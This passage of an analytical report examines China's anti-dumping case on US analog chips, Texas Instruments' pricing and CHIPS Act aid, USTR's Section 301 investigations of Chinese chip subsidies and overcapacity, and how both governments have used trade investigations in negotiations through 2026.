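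The share of the whole Chinese market is more relevant to injury. *China's semiconductor strategy* (Catarata, 2025) attributed the 41 percent to Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and onsemi together, but the case counts chips by where they were made, not by who sells them. The brokerage Soochow Securities estimated Chinese demand in 2024 at 3.5 billion chips (cited in Wei, 2025, *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market*), which would put the US share that year at about 45 percent, so it had probably risen. Soochow also estimated that domestic companies supplied a third of demand, but it gave no earlier figure, so Chinese producers may have lost or gained share.

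### Chinese companies' results

The main evidence of harm to Chinese companies is a fall in gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs. In 2024 they fell 33 percent on average for Chinese analog chips, 39 percent for interface chips and 23 percent for gate drivers, according to ijiwei. These are probably relative declines rather than percentage points. If so, a 33 percent decline would reduce a 45 percent margin to about 30 percent, which is a serious loss but still a reasonable margin.

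The figures are averages for unnamed companies and come from a news report rather than company accounts. Still, a drop in margins fits MOFCOM's statement that the imports had pushed down domestic prices.

Trade press reports from 2023 support the claim of harm. That May, Texas Instruments cut its analog prices in China by 20 to 30 percent, according to IBS Electronics' *Texas Instruments Cuts Local Analog IC Prices* (2023). IBS, a distributor, named four Chinese companies that were already suffering, including Awinic and Shengbang (SG Micro's Chinese name). An industry insider told Yicai Global (2023) that the cuts would hurt companies that depended on low prices and made the same kinds of product as Texas Instruments. In July, Liu and Chan's *Consumer PMIC price cut pressure not abating* described a price war that was also putting pressure on Taiwanese companies. Chinese suppliers were still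 affected in August, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Texas Instruments*.

Much of that price war was over power management chips, which supply the parts of a device with steady voltages. The dumping case doesn't cover those chips. The 2023 reports are therefore better evidence for the January complaint, which concerned mature-node chips in general, than for the case that followed.

Not all Chinese companies have complained. In September 2025 SG Micro told Yicai that the dumping investigation would have little effect on its results, and that demand had been recovering moderately since the start of the year. SG Micro sells thousands of products, so it could lose money on interface chips without much effect on its overall results. But if American competition in these chips had badly damaged the company, it would probably have expected a duty to help it more.

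### Why prices fell

A glut should push down every supplier's prices, which should recover once customers have used up their stocks. Most of this happened. Customers overbought during the shortage, and Texas Instruments (2023) said in January 2023 that they were reducing their inventories. The company's second-quarter sales were weak in every market except cars, according to Lu's *Texas Instruments' 2Q23 results show confidence in 300mm wafer strategic focus*. It reported third-quarter analog revenue 16 percent lower than a year earlier. That quarter, prices fell 13 percent for analog power chips and 9 percent for analog signal chips, according to the price index in Supplyframe's *Aggressive Pricing Competition for Analog ICs* (2024).

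The glut doesn't explain why American suppliers sold more. Customers with full warehouses usually buy fewer chips, but the petition shows US shipments to China rising 12 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2024. Prices fell over the same period and other foreign suppliers lost market share, which suggests that American suppliers were cutting prices to gain share.

Texas Instruments' price cuts were meant to win back the many Chinese customers who had switched to Chinese chips when they couldn't get its chips during the shortage, according to an insider in SemiMedia's *Insider* (2023). Reports cited in TrendForce's *China's Probe into U.S. Chip Subsidies May Target Texas Instruments* (2025) gave the same motive and said the company also wanted to reduce its inventory. Supplyframe found that other analog suppliers followed its lead, including Microchip in the United States and Infineon, NXP and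 STMicroelectronics in Europe. When asked in April 2024 about China's push for local suppliers, Texas Instruments' finance chief said "we compete to win there", according to a transcript from Insider Monkey.

If US chipmakers' price cuts were aimed at China, prices should have fallen further there than in the United States. No public data compare prices in the two countries, though the answers to MOFCOM's questionnaires might.

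Larger wafers help explain how Texas Instruments could afford to cut prices, but not why it did so in May 2023. Chipmakers process silicon in round wafers and then cut them into chips. A 300-millimeter wafer has four times the area of a 150-millimeter one but costs much less than four times as much to process, so each chip is cheaper. If these savings had caused the price cuts, the company's profit margins should have held up as prices fell, and prices should have stayed low. Texas Instruments did keep a gross margin of 58 percent in 2024. But it was still starting wafers at its last 150-millimeter factories until October 2025, and in 2026 it raised prices while expanding its 300-millimeter production.

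Competition among Chinese companies probably hurt their margins too. Wei reported that fierce competition had narrowed margins and that most local companies were still concentrated in cheaper products. US export controls also pushed some Chinese manufacturers from advanced chips into analog ones, according to analysts cited by Fierce Electronics. If competition among Chinese companies was the main cause, margins should have fallen just as much on products that American companies hardly sell, and should stay low as American prices rise. The data needed to check either prediction is not public. However, the rising US market share counts against this explanation, because if Chinese companies were driving prices down, they should have been taking sales from American ones.

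If subsidies had driven the fall, prices should have dropped after the aid arrived and stayed low as it grew. The opposite happened at Texas Instruments:

| Period | Prices | CHIPS Act aid received |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reported cuts of 20–30% in China | Almost none |
| 2024 | The three chips above end the year 46–53% below early 2022 | $588 million |
| 2025 | Down 2–3% across the company | $670 million |
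| 12 months to September 2026 | Flat in the first half of 2026, then rising | $1.6 billion |

The aid was also too small to explain much of the fall in prices. In 2024 the tax credit was worth 3.8 percent of the company's sales, or about 0.04 yuan per CAN transceiver, a chip whose price fell by 0.97 yuan. The company makes about a fifth of its sales in China. Even if it had spent the entire credit on price cuts there, the credit would explain only about a fifth of the fall in that chip's price.

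Texas Instruments may still have cut prices in anticipation of the aid, but the new capacity came too late to add to the glut. The company received a $555 million grant payment early in 2026 for starting production at its newest factory in Sherman, Texas (Texas Instruments, 2026), more than a year after the petition's price data ended.

### Prices and demand in 2026

The first reports of price increases came in August 2025, a month before MOFCOM opened the dumping case. Texas Instruments was raising prices by 10 to 30 percent on more than 60,000 products for Chinese customers, according to EMSNow's *Texas Instruments Reportedly Launches Largest-Ever China Price Hike*. But in October Texas Instruments (2025) said prices were falling slightly and that nothing unusual was happening in any market. In January Texas Instruments (2026) put the decline for 2025 at 2 or 3 percent. Both accounts could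 be true if the increases applied to list prices and large customers negotiated lower ones, but the company's figure is an average across all countries, so it is weak evidence about prices in China.

The evidence for 2026 is more consistent. EMSNow's *Analog Devices Reportedly Plans 10–30% Price Hike from Feb. 2026* reported that Analog Devices, the second-largest analog chipmaker, planned to raise prices. SemiMedia's *TI to raise prices across product portfolio* (2026) reported that Texas Instruments then told customers new prices would apply from 1 July. On its July earnings call, Texas Instruments (2026) said prices had been flat in the first half of the year, when they would normally have slipped, and that it had begun raising them. Ryder's *Texas Instruments Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reported that the company was seeing some improvement by October, mainly in analog chips.

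Demand had also recovered. Analog revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 32 percent higher than a year earlier, and industrial sales passed their 2022 peak. Yang (2026) reports in *德州仪器 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 24.25 亿美元* that Texas Instruments' gross margin reached 64.2 percent, nearly 7 points higher than a year before. China led the growth in sales to carmakers in the second quarter, mainly because of electric and hybrid cars.

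It is much harder to argue now than in 2025 that US chips are still injuring Chinese chipmakers by pushing down their prices, because the largest US supplier is raising its own. MOFCOM can still rule on 2022 to 2024, the period its dumping case examines, since higher prices now don't undo earlier losses. If Chinese margins stay low despite the recovery, competition among Chinese companies will be the more likely cause.

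However, Chinese imports of US analog chips in July 2025 were more than four times as high as a year earlier, a record, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2025). But this figure covers only one month, during a tariff dispute that may have led buyers to stock up, and S&P described US supplies as still small overall.

The Chinese industry could make a better case that US chips threaten future injury. Texas Instruments says it has enough factory space for the next three years and can add equipment as demand grows. In the next slump, it could again have more chips than it can sell and a reason to cut prices, and this time US aid would have helped build its factories. But with demand this strong, MOFCOM would have little evidence of such a threat.

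### Chinese buyers and the sales at stake

Chinese carmakers and equipment makers gained from the price cuts. Soochow put the average price of the covered chips at 1.6 yuan (22 US cents). If that price followed a 52 percent fall, buyers were paying about 3.3 yuan in 2022, and the 1.59 billion US chips they bought in 2024 would have cost about 2.8 billion yuan ($390 million) more at the 2022 price. This overstates the saving on US chips, because 2022 prices reflected the shortage and buyers would have bought fewer chips at 3.3 yuan, but it excludes what they saved on Chinese chips, which also became cheaper. The injury test counts only Chinese chipmakers' losses, which were largely gains for their Chinese customers.

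Soochow valued the US chips that might face duties at about 2.5 billion yuan ($350 million) a year. That estimate is the source of the headline claim that the case could open up a market of that size. Chinese companies would win all of it only if every buyer stopped buying American chips and none switched to European suppliers. The full amount is less than 1 percent of China's analog chip market, which one research institute put at more than 350 billion yuan. Soochow's estimate may be too low, since Bernstein's figures imply that Texas Instruments alone sells about $360 million of these chips in China.

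Investors were briefly more optimistic than the companies. SG Micro's shares rose 20 percent on the first trading day after the announcement, then fell nearly 5 percent the next day. Belling, a smaller rival, said the case could help increase local companies' market share. But SG Micro had only 5,900 products and Belling about 4,560, while Texas Instruments has at least 80,000, so customers that buy many kinds of chip from one supplier could not easily replace Texas Instruments.

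A duty would be harder on buyers now than during the glut. In July 2026 Texas Instruments said it was delivering chips in roughly 15 weeks, while some competitors were quoting a year. Chinese manufacturers that had to switch suppliers might wait much longer for parts, unless Chinese suppliers had enough approved chips ready to sell.

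## The US case against China's chip subsidies

The US government has made much the same complaint about Chinese mature-node chips as Chinese chipmakers made about American ones. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a Section 301 investigation on 23 December 2024, three weeks before MOFCOM's statement. A year later, USTR found that China had unfairly targeted the industry "for dominance". China seems to subsidize its chipmakers more heavily, relative to their sales, than the United States does. But USTR's finding rests mainly on what China intends and might do, while the Chinese chipmakers complained of losses they said they had already suffered.

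### The allegations

USTR opened the investigation without a petition from American companies. In *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation; Hearing; and Request for Public Comments* (2024), USTR alleges that China sets market share targets for chips and pursues them not only through large state subsidies but also through Communist Party control of companies, restricted market access, low wages and forced technology transfer.

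The investigation focused on mature-node chips, including those used in cars, medical devices, power grids and weapons. It also covered the silicon carbide wafers that some power chips require. USTR's main evidence was that China had nearly doubled its share of the world's capacity for mature-node logic chips in six years, and that announced factories would bring that share to about half by 2029. USTR added that this growth was already discouraging investment elsewhere, but it named no canceled projects.

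Officials mostly described the harm as a future risk. Katherine Tai, the trade representative at the time, said cheap Chinese chips "threaten to significantly harm" competition, according to Fortune's *The U.S. launches investigation of Chinese-made chips* (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said two-thirds of US products contained Chinese-made mature-node chips and that about half of companies did not know whether their products did. The two-thirds figure shows how widespread the chips are but not how many there are, because a product with one counts the same as a product with a hundred.

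### The finding of December 2025

USTR received 26 written comments and held a hearing on 11 March 2025. China declined USTR's request for consultations. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) counts more than 100 central and local plans for the chip industry over 25 years, with over 170 numerical targets. China's last published market share targets were 80 percent of sales at home and 56 percent abroad.

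USTR called this policy unreasonable, arguing that Chinese companies have little freedom to ignore the plans and that the plans push out foreign companies regardless of market forces. It also said that buyers who depend on Chinese chips become vulnerable to pressure, citing China's export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony.

The targets are good evidence of China's intent, but they do little to show harm. USTR reasoned that Chinese companies can gain market share only if foreign companies lose it. That is true, but foreign sales can still rise if the market grows. If a market doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while the foreign share falls from 90 to 60 percent, foreign sales rise from $90 billion to $120 billion. China is also far from its targets. Chinese companies account for 4.5 percent of world chip shipments and American companies for more than half, according to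 industry figures in Tom's Hardware.

USTR's notice contains no total for Chinese subsidies, no price comparison and no figure for lost American sales. A countervailing duty case would need all three, or close equivalents.

### The tariff schedule

USTR imposed a new tariff on Chinese chips from 23 December 2025 but set it at zero. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027, and USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days earlier, by 24 May. No notice changing this schedule had been found by early December 2026.

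Chinese chips already face a 50 percent US tariff from an earlier Section 301 case on forced technology transfer, and the 2027 increase will be added to it. Bloomberg interpreted the delay as an effort to stabilize relations after the October 2025 truce, according to Oninvest's *U.S. postpones imposing duties on Chinese chips until mid-2027*.

The tariff's coverage doesn't match the investigation's concerns well. Its 18 product codes sort chips by function, such as processors, memory and amplifiers, so it covers advanced chips as well as mature-node ones. The codes also cover silicon, wafers and single transistors, but not finished goods. The tariff would therefore not apply to a Chinese chip inside an imported washing machine, although chips inside other products were one of USTR's main concerns.

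### How China supports its chipmakers

Many of the public details come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's lobby group, which has an interest in making Chinese support look large. It published *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020) to argue for American subsidies two years before the CHIPS Act. The main forms of support are:

- State investment funds buy shares in chip companies. The first two national funds had about $50 billion, and a third, launched in May 2024, has roughly $47.5 billion. Local governments run smaller funds.
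- Ministries and state-owned companies also put in equity, and state banks lend at low rates, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025).
- As of 2020, companies making chips below 65 nanometers paid no corporate tax for five years, and those making chips below 130 nanometers paid none for two. China also refunded the 13 percent value-added tax on equipment for 29 listed manufacturers.
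- Local governments offer factory land free or at a discount.
- Industrial plans push Chinese manufacturers to design domestic chips into their products. This costs the government little but gives chipmakers more certain demand.

China's tax relief matters most for a comparison with the United States. Mature-node producers qualify for it directly because its thresholds include processes much older than 28 nanometers. By contrast, only about a tenth of the CHIPS Act's manufacturing awards went to mature-node and mid-range chips.

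### How large the support is

The best estimates come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that collects subsidy data from the accounts of large manufacturers. It estimates that chip subsidies average just over 2 percent of company revenue worldwide, but reached nearly 10 percent for Chinese companies in 2021 and 2022. Chip sales were booming in those years, so weak revenue does not explain the high ratio. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* shows that support has since risen in most regions, but that Chinese companies still receive more relative to their revenue.

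| Estimate | Period | Aid counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD database | 2021–22 | Grants, tax relief and cheap loans | Nearly 10% of revenue for Chinese chip companies |
| Earlier OECD study | 2014–18 | Also equity | More than $50 billion for 21 companies worldwide |
| Estimate reported by Tom's Hardware | 2014–23 | Direct support for the whole chip industry | China spent about 3.6 times as much as the US |

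The earlier study, OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets*, covered 21 large companies from several countries. Chinese companies received 86 percent of the below-market equity, according to TechNode (2019), and support for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, exceeded 40 percent of its revenue. The 40 percent figure is not directly comparable with the newer database's 10 percent for Chinese companies, because it covers one heavily supported company and includes equity, which the newer database leaves out.

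The Tom's Hardware comparison is less useful for judging the current position because it ends before most CHIPS Act payments and before China's third national fund.

Thurk, Pinelopi Goldberg and three others found in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that China's support is not an outlier given the size of its market. This finding and the OECD's can both be true because China buys far more chips than its own companies make, so a subsidy that is modest relative to the Chinese market can be large relative to Chinese companies' sales. For a trade case, sales are the better measure, because a subsidy affects prices through the companies that receive it.

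### Why cheap loans and equity are hard to count

To calculate the subsidy in a cheap loan, an investigator must estimate what a commercial lender would have charged. Suppose a state bank lends a chipmaker $1 billion at 3 percent, when a private bank would have charged 8 percent because the company is losing money. The subsidy is $50 million a year, but comparing the loan with an official benchmark rate of 3 percent would show none. State banks issue most corporate loans in China, at rates close to the official benchmark, so there are few private loans to use for comparison.

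Subsidies through equity are even harder to measure. Suppose a state fund buys $1 billion of shares when private investors would expect to earn 12 percent a year. If the fund accepts 4 percent, the company gains $80 million a year compared with private financing. If the fund earns 12 percent, there may be no subsidy. But the return won't be known for years, and early losses don't settle the question because private investors also accept them on new chip factories.

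The OECD is still working on adding equity to its database, so its estimate of nearly 10 percent is probably too low for Chinese chip companies, which rely heavily on state funds.

Read literally, China's rule on share purchases would count all the money its three national funds, which total about $97.5 billion, put into chipmakers as a subsidy. MOFCOM could hardly apply the rule to the US government's $8.9 billion purchase of Intel shares and reject it for China's funds.

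### Comparing the two cases

| Point | Chinese support | US support |
|---|---|---|
| Size relative to sales | Nearly 10% in 2021–22, without equity | 2.0–5.4% for Texas Instruments in 2025 |
| Records | Company reports are becoming less detailed | Federal awards are public, but state aid has no single total |
| Capacity | About half of mature-node logic by 2029 (forecast) | 14% of all chip capacity by 2032, up from 10% (forecast) |
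| Harm to the other side | Mostly feared | Real losses for some companies, but a weak link to subsidies |

The gap in size is probably real but narrower than it was. The Texas Instruments figures come from the earlier calculations and include the factory tax credit, which was worth little before 2024. They cover one company with an unusually large grant, so the average for American mature-node producers may be lower. The OECD figures are also grouped by company rather than by country, and some of the support they count for American and European chipmakers comes from China, where those companies have factories.

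American subsidy records are better than China's. US accounting rules adopted in 2021 require companies to report government assistance, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces them. Many Chinese companies used to list their grants individually but now report a single total. China does notify its subsidies to the WTO, most recently in June 2025. The OECD found that 70 percent of members made no notification that year. But a notification lists government programs and may not show how much each company received. An American petitioner would therefore find it harder to calculate a subsidy rate for a Chinese chipmaker than MOFCOM would for Texas Instruments.

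Subsidies seem to have added capacity in both countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) that US capacity would roughly triple between 2022 and 2032 and reach 14 percent of the world total, compared with 8 percent without action. MOFCOM could cite that forecast as evidence from the US industry itself that subsidies lead to new factories, though most of the money is for advanced chips.

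The OECD estimated that subsidies explain almost 60 percent of Chinese companies' gains in world market share. The estimate covers 15 industries combined, and chips may be an exception. Global Trade Alert cites research finding that state funding achieved far more in China's clean-energy industries, where hundreds of companies competed and supply chains were already in place, than in semiconductors.

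The Chinese complaint has more evidence of actual losses than the US case does, because prices and margins fell in 2023 and 2024. American suppliers sold more interface chips and gate drivers in China during those years, which is hard to reconcile with USTR's claim that China was displacing foreign companies. China's new factories could still hurt American producers later, and USTR can act before they do. But USTR has not shown how much of the new capacity depends on subsidies or how far prices would fall, which weakens its case.

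### The overcapacity investigation

On 11 March 2026, USTR opened a much wider set of Section 301 investigations, covering 16 economies including China, the European Union and Japan. They concern what USTR calls structural excess capacity, meaning factories that keep producing more than there is demand for because governments support them. On 25 November, USTR (2026) ruled against 14 of the 16 economies, leaving out Mexico and Norway for now.

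USTR listed nine Chinese practices it considered unreasonable, including subsidies and industrial planning, and named semiconductors among the affected industries, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). It proposed a tariff of up to 20 percent on most Chinese goods. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, and a hearing begins on 25 January. No new tariff had taken effect by 3 December, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

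Reports differ on how much the proposal would add to existing duties. Newsroom America reported that USTR would credit the duty it imposed in July over forced labor, while Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes 20% duty on most Chinese imports* (2026) described 20 percent on top of tariffs dating from 2018. Both can be right, because USTR could credit the July duty and leave the 2018 tariffs in place. The July duties were 10 or 12.5 percent, so goods from a country at the higher rate would face up to 7.5 points more. That matches the 7.5 percent tariff that Washington was already planning in August, according to Ruberry's *US tariffs target Chinese ‘overcapacity’* (2026). It also fits the statement by Jamieson Greer, the current trade representative, that the duties would "top up a few percentage points". Some goods would face a lower duty or none, and it is unclear which rate would apply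 to chips.

The idea of excess capacity is open to dispute. According to Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026), USTR took its benchmark for healthy factory use, about 80 percent, from work on the steel industry. Steel is a poor model for chips because chip factories take years to finish, so chipmakers often build ahead of demand. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, accepts that global excess capacity is a problem but argues that the tariffs will make it harder to solve.

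### China's reply

MOFCOM published its fullest answer, *China’s Position on the So-called Excess Capacity Issue*, in July 2026. In it, MOFCOM argued that excess capacity has no agreed definition, that supply and demand are rarely in balance, and that subsidies do not necessarily cause overproduction. It credited Chinese companies' success to research and competition rather than state money.

The paper is most persuasive on measurement. MOFCOM said factories ran at 74.4 percent of capacity in China in 2025 and 75.7 percent in the United States, citing Federal Reserve data for the American figure. Both are below USTR's 80 percent benchmark, so the benchmark alone cannot show that only China has overcapacity. MOFCOM also pointed out that the United States exports 80 percent of its chips. If producing more than the home market needs were proof of overcapacity, the American chip industry would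 be one of the clearest cases.

MOFCOM's defense of Chinese subsidies is weaker. It put American subsidies at $750 billion and European subsidies at €1.44 trillion but gave no total for China. Its main American example was a tax credit limited to electric cars made in North America, which the United States had abolished a year earlier. Its argument about exports also does not rebut the chip investigation, in which USTR relied on state control and market share targets rather than export volumes.

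MOFCOM accused the United States and Europe of "double standards" for calling Chinese competition unfair while using tariffs, investment limits and export controls themselves. A ministry official added that Washington has no authority to decide alone whether a trading partner has overcapacity, according to China Daily's *China's commerce ministry slams US Section 301 probe targeting overcapacity as unilateralism* (2026). When a reporter asked in August about the planned 7.5 percent tariff, MOFCOM (2026) referred back to its paper. Stan (2026) reported in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* that in November China called overcapacity "a false issue".

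No direct American answer to the charge of double standards has turned up. The most likely answer is in USTR's chip finding, where USTR objects to the Chinese state directing companies to take a set share of the market, not to subsidies as such. On that view, a government that helps pay for a factory and leaves the company to compete has done nothing comparable. The distinction has some force, since no American law sets a target for Texas Instruments' share of the world market. It is harder to maintain now that the US government owns nearly a tenth of Intel and routinely asks for equity in return for chip research awards. American officials could also say that the CHIPS Act was a response to Chinese subsidies, as the chip industry argued in 2020. That would be a reason for subsidizing, but American subsidies could still harm others.

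### Two legal routes

Section 301 requires much less of the United States than the SCM Agreement requires of China. USTR can act against conduct that is "unreasonable" and burdens American commerce, even if it breaks no international rule. USTR opens the case, decides it and chooses the remedy. It does not have to show that aid was specific, prove injury to American producers, or calculate a subsidy rate and keep the tariff within it.

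Washington could have sought a countervailing duty on Chinese chips instead, but it would have had to meet the same tests as MOFCOM. If the OECD's average of nearly 10 percent were the subsidy rate, the duty could add at most about 10 cents to a $1.00 chip. The Section 301 tariff already adds 50 cents. A heavily supported company such as SMIC might face a higher duty, but only if investigators could value its state equity.

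The simpler route, Section 301 tariffs, is vulnerable to legal challenge at the WTO, whose members have agreed to limit their tariffs and settle disputes under its rules. MOFCOM noted in March 2026 that WTO experts had ruled against earlier Section 301 tariffs, according to GMT8 Press. The United States appealed that ruling in 2020, and the tariffs stayed in place because there was no Appellate Body to hear the appeal.

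## How the investigations have been used in trade talks

China has used at least some of its trade investigations as bargaining tools. It suspended a shipping investigation in return for a US concession, and MOFCOM called two others countermeasures. The evidence that it used the two chip investigations of September 2025 this way is weaker. MOFCOM opened both a day before trade talks, and neither has a known result. The White House announced that China would end its investigations of US chip companies, but China never published such a promise.

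### Investigations of government measures

Besides subsidy and dumping cases, China has two kinds of investigation that concern a foreign government's measures instead of imports. Neither requires MOFCOM to calculate a rate or prove injury.

| | Anti-discrimination investigation | Trade barrier investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 13 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (two) |
| Legal basis | Articles 7, 36 and 37 of the Foreign Trade Law | Articles 41 and 42 of the revised law, and MOFCOM's trade barrier rules |
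| US measures covered | Tariffs, export controls and other limits on China's chip industry | Measures affecting supply chains, and measures affecting green products |
| Time limit | Usually three months, with no fixed limit on extensions | Six months, plus three at most |
| Possible result | "Corresponding measures", such as tariffs | Talks, a WTO complaint, or measures such as tariffs |
| Status in early December 2026 | No known result, extension or closure | Open until 27 December 2026 |

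### The anti-discrimination investigation

Article 7 of the Foreign Trade Law lets China respond to discriminatory trade restrictions with measures of its own. MOFCOM's notice, which Huanqiu printed in full, lists four groups of US measures:

- Section 301 tariffs since 2018 on Chinese goods, including chips
- Export controls since 2022 on chips and chipmaking equipment, and limits on Americans working on Chinese chip projects
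- The CHIPS Act's limits on business and investment in China
- Guidance from May 2025 against using advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, and against using American AI chips to train Chinese AI models

The notice also covers any other discriminatory US measure at any stage of the chip industry, from design to materials. It gave the US government 30 days to ask for consultations.

China had completed one such investigation before, against Canada, which Han Kun describes. In August 2024 Canada announced tariffs of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars and 25 percent on Chinese steel and aluminum. MOFCOM opened its investigation on 26 September, before either tariff took effect, and ruled on 8 March 2025 that the tariffs were discriminatory. It reasoned that Canada had designed the policy against China from the start, had given Chinese companies too little chance to respond, and had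 applied the tariffs to China alone. Twelve days later, China imposed tariffs of 100 percent on Canadian rapeseed oil, oil cake and peas, and 25 percent on pork and seafood.

China set the same rates as Canada, which suggests that it was matching Canada's tariffs rather than measuring the harm they did. The investigation also took more than five months, well over the usual three.

Han Kun also says that such an investigation could provide evidence for a future list of Chinese chip countermeasures and could deter other governments. The firm supports its claim about deterrence by saying that the EU and Japan put off planned measures after the Canadian ruling. It gives no details, and the EU already had duties on Chinese electric cars by then.

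The usual three-month period for the chip investigation ended on 13 December 2025. Global Trade Alert lists no outcome or revocation, but it has not updated its entry since the day MOFCOM opened the investigation. Because the notice sets no limit on extensions, MOFCOM could still resume the investigation and issue a ruling.

### The trade barrier investigations

One of the two investigations concerns US measures that MOFCOM says disrupt global supply chains, such as limits on Chinese products, on high-tech exports to China and on investment in either direction. The other, on green products, covers limits on Chinese exports and delays to new energy projects in the United States. Neither notice mentions chip subsidies, though the first investigation is broad enough to include chip export controls.

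The rules let MOFCOM suspend or terminate the investigation if Washington removes or changes the measures or offers compensation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Launches Two Trade Barrier Investigations After US 301 Actions on China* (2026). If MOFCOM finds that a barrier exists, it can hold talks, bring a WTO dispute, or take measures such as raising tariffs and limiting market access. It can also help Chinese companies petition for anti-dumping and countervailing duties, so a finding could lead to the kind of subsidy case that chipmakers wanted in January 2025.

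MOFCOM has issued findings in investigations of this kind. On 25 March 2026, two days before it opened its investigations into the United States, it ruled that Mexican restrictions on China were trade and investment barriers, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin.

MOFCOM extended both of its investigations into the United States to 27 December, citing their complexity. Global Trade Alert dates the extension notice for the green products investigation to 27 September, the day the first six months ended. The extension is the full three months the rules allow, so MOFCOM can't extend the investigations again.

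### The case for bargaining

Most of the dates are consistent with China using investigations as bargaining chips, opening them after US actions or shortly before talks and suspending them when Washington makes concessions.

| Chinese step | US action or talks |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025: MOFCOM responds to the chipmakers' complaint | The US had opened its own chip inquiry three weeks earlier |
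| 13 September 2025: two chip investigations open | The US had just listed 23 more Chinese companies; talks began in Madrid the next day |
| 10 November 2025: China suspends its shipping investigation | The US suspended its shipping measures the same day |
| 27 March 2026: two trade barrier investigations open | The US had opened two Section 301 inquiries about two weeks earlier |
| 5 August 2026: printer and copier investigation opens | Two US agencies had adopted measures against China |
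| 27 September 2026: trade barrier investigations due to end, but extended | Trump and Xi met in Washington that month |
| 9 November 2026: China extends the shipping suspension | The US extended its own shipping suspension |

*Probes launched over rising US scrutiny* (Wang, 2026) reported that a MOFCOM spokesperson called the investigations of March 2026 "reciprocal countermeasures" to the two US inquiries, so their motive does not have to be inferred from the dates. Xinhua's *China launches trade barrier investigations into US actions* (2026) presented them the same way. MOFCOM opened them a day after its minister, Wang Wentao, complained about the US inquiries to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, at a WTO meeting in Cameroon.

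MOFCOM was just as open in August. It included the investigation of imported printers and copiers among its countermeasures against steps by the US Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). They also included tighter export controls on drone parts. MOFCOM warned that it would go further if Washington introduced new restrictions.

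The clearest example of an exchange is in shipping. China's transport ministry was investigating the security of shipping and shipbuilding supply chains in response to a US Section 301 case on the same industries. Under the November 2025 truce, China suspended that investigation and its special port fees for a year, according to the law firm Fredrikson, while the United States suspended its own measures. Both governments extended those suspensions in November 2026.

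On 10 November, as part of the truce, MOFCOM also stopped enforcing the September 2025 extension of its optical fiber duties, according to Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal* (2025). Chinese companies had petitioned for the extension and won it, so a successful domestic petition does not keep a trade measure out of negotiations.

Some of these investigations may be meant as much to prepare for retaliation as to give China something to trade away. Experts cited in Bloomberg's *Why China Is Investigating US Green Tariffs Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) said China was building a legal basis for responding to new US duties. The Supreme Court had struck down most of Trump's earlier tariffs, and the Section 301 inquiries could lead to new ones. An academic said in Yicai Global's *China Readies Strong Legal Action Over US Trade Barriers, Academic Says* that the next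 steps would depend on both the findings and US actions. China can retaliate without an investigation, as it did with the drone controls, but a finding would make the retaliation easier to defend.

### The case for petitions and deadlines

MOFCOM gave a different reason for the analog chip case. It said it had acted at the request of Chinese industry, under Chinese law and WTO rules, according to CTILS's *China launches anti-dumping probe into certain U.S. analog IC chips*.

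The dates partly support this. The Jiangsu association petitioned on 23 July 2025, more than seven weeks before the Madrid talks. MOFCOM usually has 60 days to decide whether to open a case, which gave it until 21 September, so it would have had to decide around then even without the talks.

MOFCOM opened the dumping case on Saturday 13 September, eight days before its deadline. Flanders-China's *China opens anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* noted that the Madrid talks were a day away. MOFCOM opened the anti-discrimination investigation the same day, though that one had no petition and no deadline for opening. The legal timetable explains why the dumping case opened in September, but not why both investigations opened on the 13th. MOFCOM probably chose the date with the Madrid talks in mind, and perhaps also in response to the new US listings that Fortune reported.

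Legal deadlines explain the extensions better than the Washington summit does. By 27 September 2026, MOFCOM had to finish or extend the two trade barrier investigations, whatever happened at the summit. The investigations may also have needed more time because they cover much of US trade policy toward China. Extending them did postpone any finding until after the next summit, in November, but an extension unrelated to the talks would have done the same.

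MOFCOM also continued ordinary cases on US goods during the truce. In autumn 2026 it extended its anti-dumping case on pecans and renewed its duties on n-propanol. It evidently does not stop every case on US goods to keep relations good, which makes the silence about the analog chip case more unusual.

### Did the chip investigations give China leverage?

There is little sign that the chip investigations won China anything at first. The Madrid talks on 14 and 15 September produced a framework agreement on TikTok's US business, according to a review by CISTEC (2025), a Japanese center that studies export controls. If MOFCOM had hoped to discourage new controls, it failed, because on 29 September the United States introduced its "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by companies already subject to them.

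China responded on 9 October with much wider export controls of its own, including on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In its account of the truce, MOFCOM paired the suspension of these controls with the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, tariffs with tariffs, and shipping measures with shipping measures. It did not pair the chip investigations with anything. Rare earths were probably China's main source of leverage, and the chip investigations probably added little, if anything.

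### What China agreed to in November 2025

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would "terminate its various investigations" of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust and anti-dumping investigations. That would include the analog chip case and, according to Bloomberg's *China to Suspend Some Rare Earth Curbs, U.S. Chip Firm Probes* (2025), antitrust cases against Nvidia and Qualcomm.

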